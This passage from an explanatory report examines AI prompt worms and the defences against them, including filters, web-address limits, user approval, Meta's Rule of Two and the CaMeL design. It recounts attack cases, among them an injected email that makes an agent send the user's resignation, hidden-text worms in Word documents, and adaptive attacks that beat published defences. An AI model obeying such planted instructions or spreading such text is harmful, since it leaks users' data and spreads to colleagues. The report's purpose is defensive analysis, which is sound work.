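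Outsiders also depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. Nicolas Papernot, who led the work on the Toronto prototype, made this point in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* and called for mandatory reporting of security incidents. The DseWiki case supports his point, because OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks without disclosing them, according to 极客公园. Von Arx and Byrd could find the edits because the wiki was public.

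The lack of a report is stronger evidence against a worm if the worm would probably have come to light. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a prompt worm has spread between real victims. If such a worm had a 90% chance of coming to light, the lack of a report lowers that estimate to about 2%. If it had only a 30% chance, the estimate falls to about 15%. The first case is more like a destructive worm on GitHub, and the second is more like a quiet one in office documents.

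### The forecast of March 2026

Christine Lemmer-Webber wrote on 5 March 2026 that the first AI agent worm was "months away, if that". She had just seen the attack on Cline, which she considered a hint of a worm but not yet one. More than eight months later, no confirmed case matches her description. She set no deadline, so the forecast has not failed outright, but "if that" suggests she expected a worm by now.

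Her worm is also not quite the same as a prompt worm. She predicted that it would start in an open-source project that uses AI tools to review or write code, spread to other projects using credentials from the victim's machine, and vary its methods from one attack to the next. An agent that broke into projects this way would fit her prediction even if no other assistant had to follow instructions in its text.

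She was right about where worms would spread. Shai-Hulud's successors hit open-source projects throughout 2026 and used stolen credentials to move between them, though Shai-Hulud had already done both in 2025. Her prediction about how an outbreak would start has been less accurate. The TanStack wave began with a proposed code change, as she expected, but it exploited a misconfigured check and did not need an AI reviewer.

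An AI worm is predicted to change its methods as it spreads, which would best distinguish it from an ordinary worm. The Toronto prototype did this in a laboratory. JFrog found ten variants of testmetest's files in the wild, but all ten contained the same program, which the attackers had encoded in different ways. SANDWORM_MODE had a feature that would have let a model rewrite its code, but the attackers had left it switched off.

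## What fixes and defences have changed

The makers of assistants have fixed most of the exploits described so far, usually by closing the particular route each one used. Their more general defences either use training and filters to make the model less likely to obey a stranger's text, or use ordinary software to limit what the assistant can do if the model obeys anyway. The table shows which of a worm's six parts each defence acts on.

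| Defence | Part it acts on | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training and filters | Obedience | Wordings they don't recognise |
| Limits on web addresses | Action, if it sends data out or fetches orders | Copies in emails and documents |
| Approval by a person | Action and onward transport | Requests that people approve without reading |
| Rule of Two | Entry, action or onward transport, depending on the design | Text saved in one session and read in another |
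| CaMeL, which plans before it reads untrusted text | Obedience and action | Text copied into something the user asked for |
| Removing hidden text | Copying | Instructions that look like normal prose |

Microsoft's checks on memory target persistence, but no defence can remove it altogether, because emails and documents have to stay where the user can find them.

### Training and filters

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini's classifiers look for malicious instructions in retrieved emails and files and discard any they find. The software also adds reminders for Gemini to do the user's task and ignore other instructions. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that when someone finds a new attack, Google generates variations on it and retrains its defences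 on them. He says this has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but gives no rate.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model the company trained to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The model proposes an injection, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, and uses the copy's reasoning and actions to revise the injection before its final attempt. In one attack it produced, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

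Such training covers the attacks that a maker has found and perhaps others like them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's NCSC post, warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people use on other people. A filter then has to detect whether a plausible business request is a lie, often without the necessary context. A worm disguised as a software licence or a source-tracking rule is hard to filter for the same reason.

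### When attackers adapt to the defence

A defence can do well against a fixed list of old attacks and still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) looked for an attack that would beat each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their programs repeatedly proposed an attack, measured how well it worked and revised it. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

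Two of the defences change the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks also beat three of the four filters, including Google's commercial Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time.

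The automated search had the advantage of a great deal of computing power and used the filters' confidence scores as a guide, which a stranger attacking Copilot would not normally see. The human participants had less information but still broke every defence they faced. In one set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while each scenario was broken by at least one participant.

Nasr and colleagues did not test whether an adapted wording would survive being copied from hop to hop. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences puts fixed limits on an assistant's tools, so these results are not evidence against such limits.

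### Success rates in 2026

Models have become much better at ignoring familiar injections. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and other services. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of attacks on an agent with no added defence, and in at most 0.7% when a defence was added. The paper attributes these low rates to the training of the underlying model.

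The same agent did far worse when the attacker planted misleading data instead of an instruction. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence. A strict version of CaMeL stopped them all, but they succeeded 22.2% to 50.0% of the time against the other defences. A filter called Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 34.9% of 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 data attacks.

The low rate for instructions is encouraging, but it was measured with known attacks that nobody had adapted to this agent. The high rate for data does not measure how often a worm would spread, because the worm's text must also get the assistant to copy it.

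OpenAI says one carefully developed attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee. The attack closely resembles ShadowLeak, which Radware said worked every time. Neither company says how many attempts it made, and they may have tested different versions. A 50% rate would still be more than enough for the worm in the firm example, which assumed 20%.

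### Whether anyone expects to eliminate it

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as reliably as programmers can prevent SQL injection. He advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI similarly wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams.

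Both concern whether a model can always be trusted to ignore an attacker. An imperfect defence can still stop a worm if it keeps R below 1.

### Limits on web addresses

OpenAI restricts which addresses ChatGPT can open by itself. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the software first checks whether the exact address is in an index of public pages, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. One that the model has just built from the contents of an email will probably be missing from the index, in which case ChatGPT either tries another site or warns the user.

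OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites too weak, because a trusted site may redirect the browser to an untrusted one. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, and people would learn to click through the warnings.

The assistant can still leak a little information through its choice of which public pages to open. ZombieAgent spelled out stolen addresses in a similar way. An attacker now needs pages that are already in the index, and each request reveals very little. That might be enough to steal a login code, but stealing a mailbox this way would be slow. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger suggests stopping an agent from opening the same URL twice in a session, which would reduce the leak further.

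He also warns that the check helps only where OpenAI's developers have used it. An earlier version was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. By June 2025, Google's Gemini blocked outside images and removed suspicious links from its answers, but Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that these limits did not cover the tool Gemini used to open web pages. An attacker could use that tool to obtain the user's saved information and location until Google blocked this. In his 2026 Embrace The Red account of the Copilot attacks, Rehberger wrote that he didn't think Copilot had yet adopted a public-address check like Google's and OpenAI's.

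Limits on which web addresses an assistant can open make it harder for a worm to rely on the attacker's server. ZombieAgent needed such a server to collect email addresses, and the worm in *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed one to repair its text. Sending a worm new instructions remotely would also take longer to set up, because ChatGPT would not automatically open a new page of instructions until the crawler had found it. But a worm that spreads through replies or shared documents doesn't need to open a web address. OpenAI also notes that checking an address does not make the page's contents trustworthy.

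### Approval before sending

The agent in Atlas asks the user before it sends an email or completes a purchase. Google's Gemini asks before some risky operations, such as deleting a calendar event. These requests come from software around the model, so they can work even when an attacker has fooled the model, unless the attacker can switch them off, as Rehberger did in GitHub Copilot.

Requiring approval limits a worm only to the extent that people read what they approve. In the example of the firm, R is 1.6. If staff stop one infected message in ten, R falls to 1.44 and the outbreak continues. They would have to stop more than three in eight to bring R below 1. Meta and OpenAI both recommend approval, but neither gives a figure for how often people notice something wrong.

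Asking users for approval more often may not help, because people get used to agreeing. It also makes the assistant less useful, for example to someone who has to check 50 drafts a day. OpenAI tries to ask only when necessary. Its Safe Url safeguard looks for requests that would send out information from the conversation, then either shows the user that information or blocks the request. It covers web searches and page visits in Deep Research. It is designed to catch leaks, so it may miss a worm whose text contains nothing private.

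### The Rule of Two between sessions

Meta applies its Rule of Two to one session at a time, and each new session starts with an empty context window. An agent that needs all three of the rule's capabilities must either be supervised or split the work. For example, it could research a subject on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems.

The rule limits what the agent can do in each of Meta's examples. A travel assistant must ask before booking and can't open web addresses it has made up. A web researcher works in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to internal systems can read only material from approved authors, which excludes most of the public code and documentation a programmer might want.

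The danger from a worm lies in the data passed between sessions. If an agent saves notes about a stranger's web page in one session and sends emails about them in the next, each session can seem to follow the rule. The software has to keep treating the notes as untrusted, as Zha and Wang's RTW-A does with its file labels.

David C recommends a simpler principle, which comes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that reads someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This would deal well with infected emails from colleagues, which get past a trusted-sender rule. A colleague isn't allowed to send email from the user's account, so an assistant that had just read the colleague's message wouldn't be either. However, the assistant would then need the user's help to send a reply.

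### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works with the example of a user who wants to send Bob a message about a meeting, when Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel.

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the channel. It writes a short program: read the channel, find Bob's address, send the message.
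2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the channel's messages.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before the message goes out, a fixed policy checks the tags and either allows or refuses the action.

If someone has posted an instruction in the channel to forward the user's files, the files aren't forwarded, because the program has no step for that. The instruction could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy can block any address that came from the channel, but that blocks Bob's real one too, which is one reason the defence makes the assistant less useful. Another is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing what the emails or messages contain, so it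 can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever the client's email asks".

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The rival system completed 59. The rival system's developers had to adapt CaMeL to run the comparison, and they had an interest in the result.

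Other tests suggest that how much these defences impair ordinary tasks depends heavily on the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks against five models protected by CaMeL or a similar system, DRIFT. The attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 52.4% against GPT-4o-mini without such protection. One combination of model and defence completed 26% of ordinary tasks, and another completed 67%.

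Developers can reduce some of CaMeL's drawbacks. CaMeL has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, so each tool needs a description of what it returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found these descriptions necessary for reasonable performance, but a developer needs to add them only once. CaMeL also checks its policies as each tool runs, so a long task may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs, against rules about the order of events. If the plan breaks a rule, their software shows the privileged model how, so that the model can write a better plan.

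CaMeL's protection also depends on good policies and a sound interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python, the language CaMeL's plans use, make it hard to guarantee where information flows.

#### Would CaMeL stop a worm?

CaMeL would probably stop a worm that has to make an assistant send an email nobody asked for. It might not stop Måløy's Word worm, which spreads when the user asks for a new document based on an infected one, because writing text from that source is already part of the plan. The quarantined model could follow the hidden instructions far enough to include them in its draft. The interpreter would record that the draft came from an untrusted source, but a policy against using such drafts would also block the work the user requested.

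The next reader's defences would then matter. If a colleague's assistant also used CaMeL, the copied text could not choose which tools the assistant used, though it might get into another draft. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to several agents and restricts what they can send to one another, as well as protecting each agent separately. This comes closer than the original design to limiting spread from one agent to the next, but only among agents that use the system.

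### Measures against copying

A maker can also try to stop the copies from spreading. For example, software could make all the text an assistant generates visible against its background and move hidden comments into view. The assistant could still make the copy, but the user could see it before sharing the document. The software would have to check the background colour, since white text is normal in a dark table heading.

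Marking the origin of copied text could help an assistant decide how much to trust it. CaMeL's tags do this while a task is running, but the next assistant can't use them if they disappear when the text goes into an email. A label that travelled with the text would need support from several assistant makers, because Gemini might read what Copilot wrote. An attacker could remove or forge an ordinary label. A cryptographic signature would make forgery harder, but a document signed by Copilot could still contain unsafe text.

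Limits on automatic sending can directly lower R. OpenAI compares agents to customer-service staff whose employer limits the refunds they can give, since some customers will fool them. A maker could likewise limit how many new people an assistant can write to without approval. In the firm, R reaches 1 once an infected assistant has sent 25 messages, so a limit of five a day would contain the outbreak only if someone cleaned up each infected assistant within five days. The limit would also hinder legitimate work, such as inviting 200 people to an event.

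### Changing every assistant at once

The maker of a hosted assistant can change it for every customer without waiting for them to install anything. According to Gavish, Google keeps rules about tools, web addresses and user approval in a central system, which lets it block a new attack faster than it could retrain a model. Such a fix might block one known piece of text, which would work best against a worm that copies itself exactly.

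Fixing a worm quickly matters because an outbreak grows with each round. Suppose the firm's worm starts from one infection, each round takes a day, and there is no shortage of people to infect. There would be about 70 cases on average after seven rounds and about 1,900 after 14. A maker that blocked the worm in one week instead of two would prevent most of those 1,900 infections.

Makers have often taken months to fix flaws that researchers reported privately. OpenAI took almost three months to fix ZombieAgent, and Microsoft took about four to fix EchoLeak. They might move faster during a real outbreak, when a crude block is better than waiting for a careful repair. But Måløy got past both of Microsoft's fixes for the Word worm, even though the second replaced the whole model. A maker's fix also doesn't always protect every customer. iTnews notes that Microsoft's Outlook fix works only for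 customers that turn on a setting.

The arrangement that allows a quick fix also gives millions of people the same flaw, which is why R was so much higher inside the firm than among mixed recipients. A company could use several products so that a smaller share of its staff had the same flaw, but it would then depend on several makers for fixes. AgentHopper also showed that one text can carry instructions for more than one product.

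A central fix does not necessarily remove the copies of a worm already in people's mailboxes and documents. These may do nothing for months, until the assistant's maker introduces a new model that follows their instructions. To prevent this, the maker could keep samples of old worms and test each new model on them before release.
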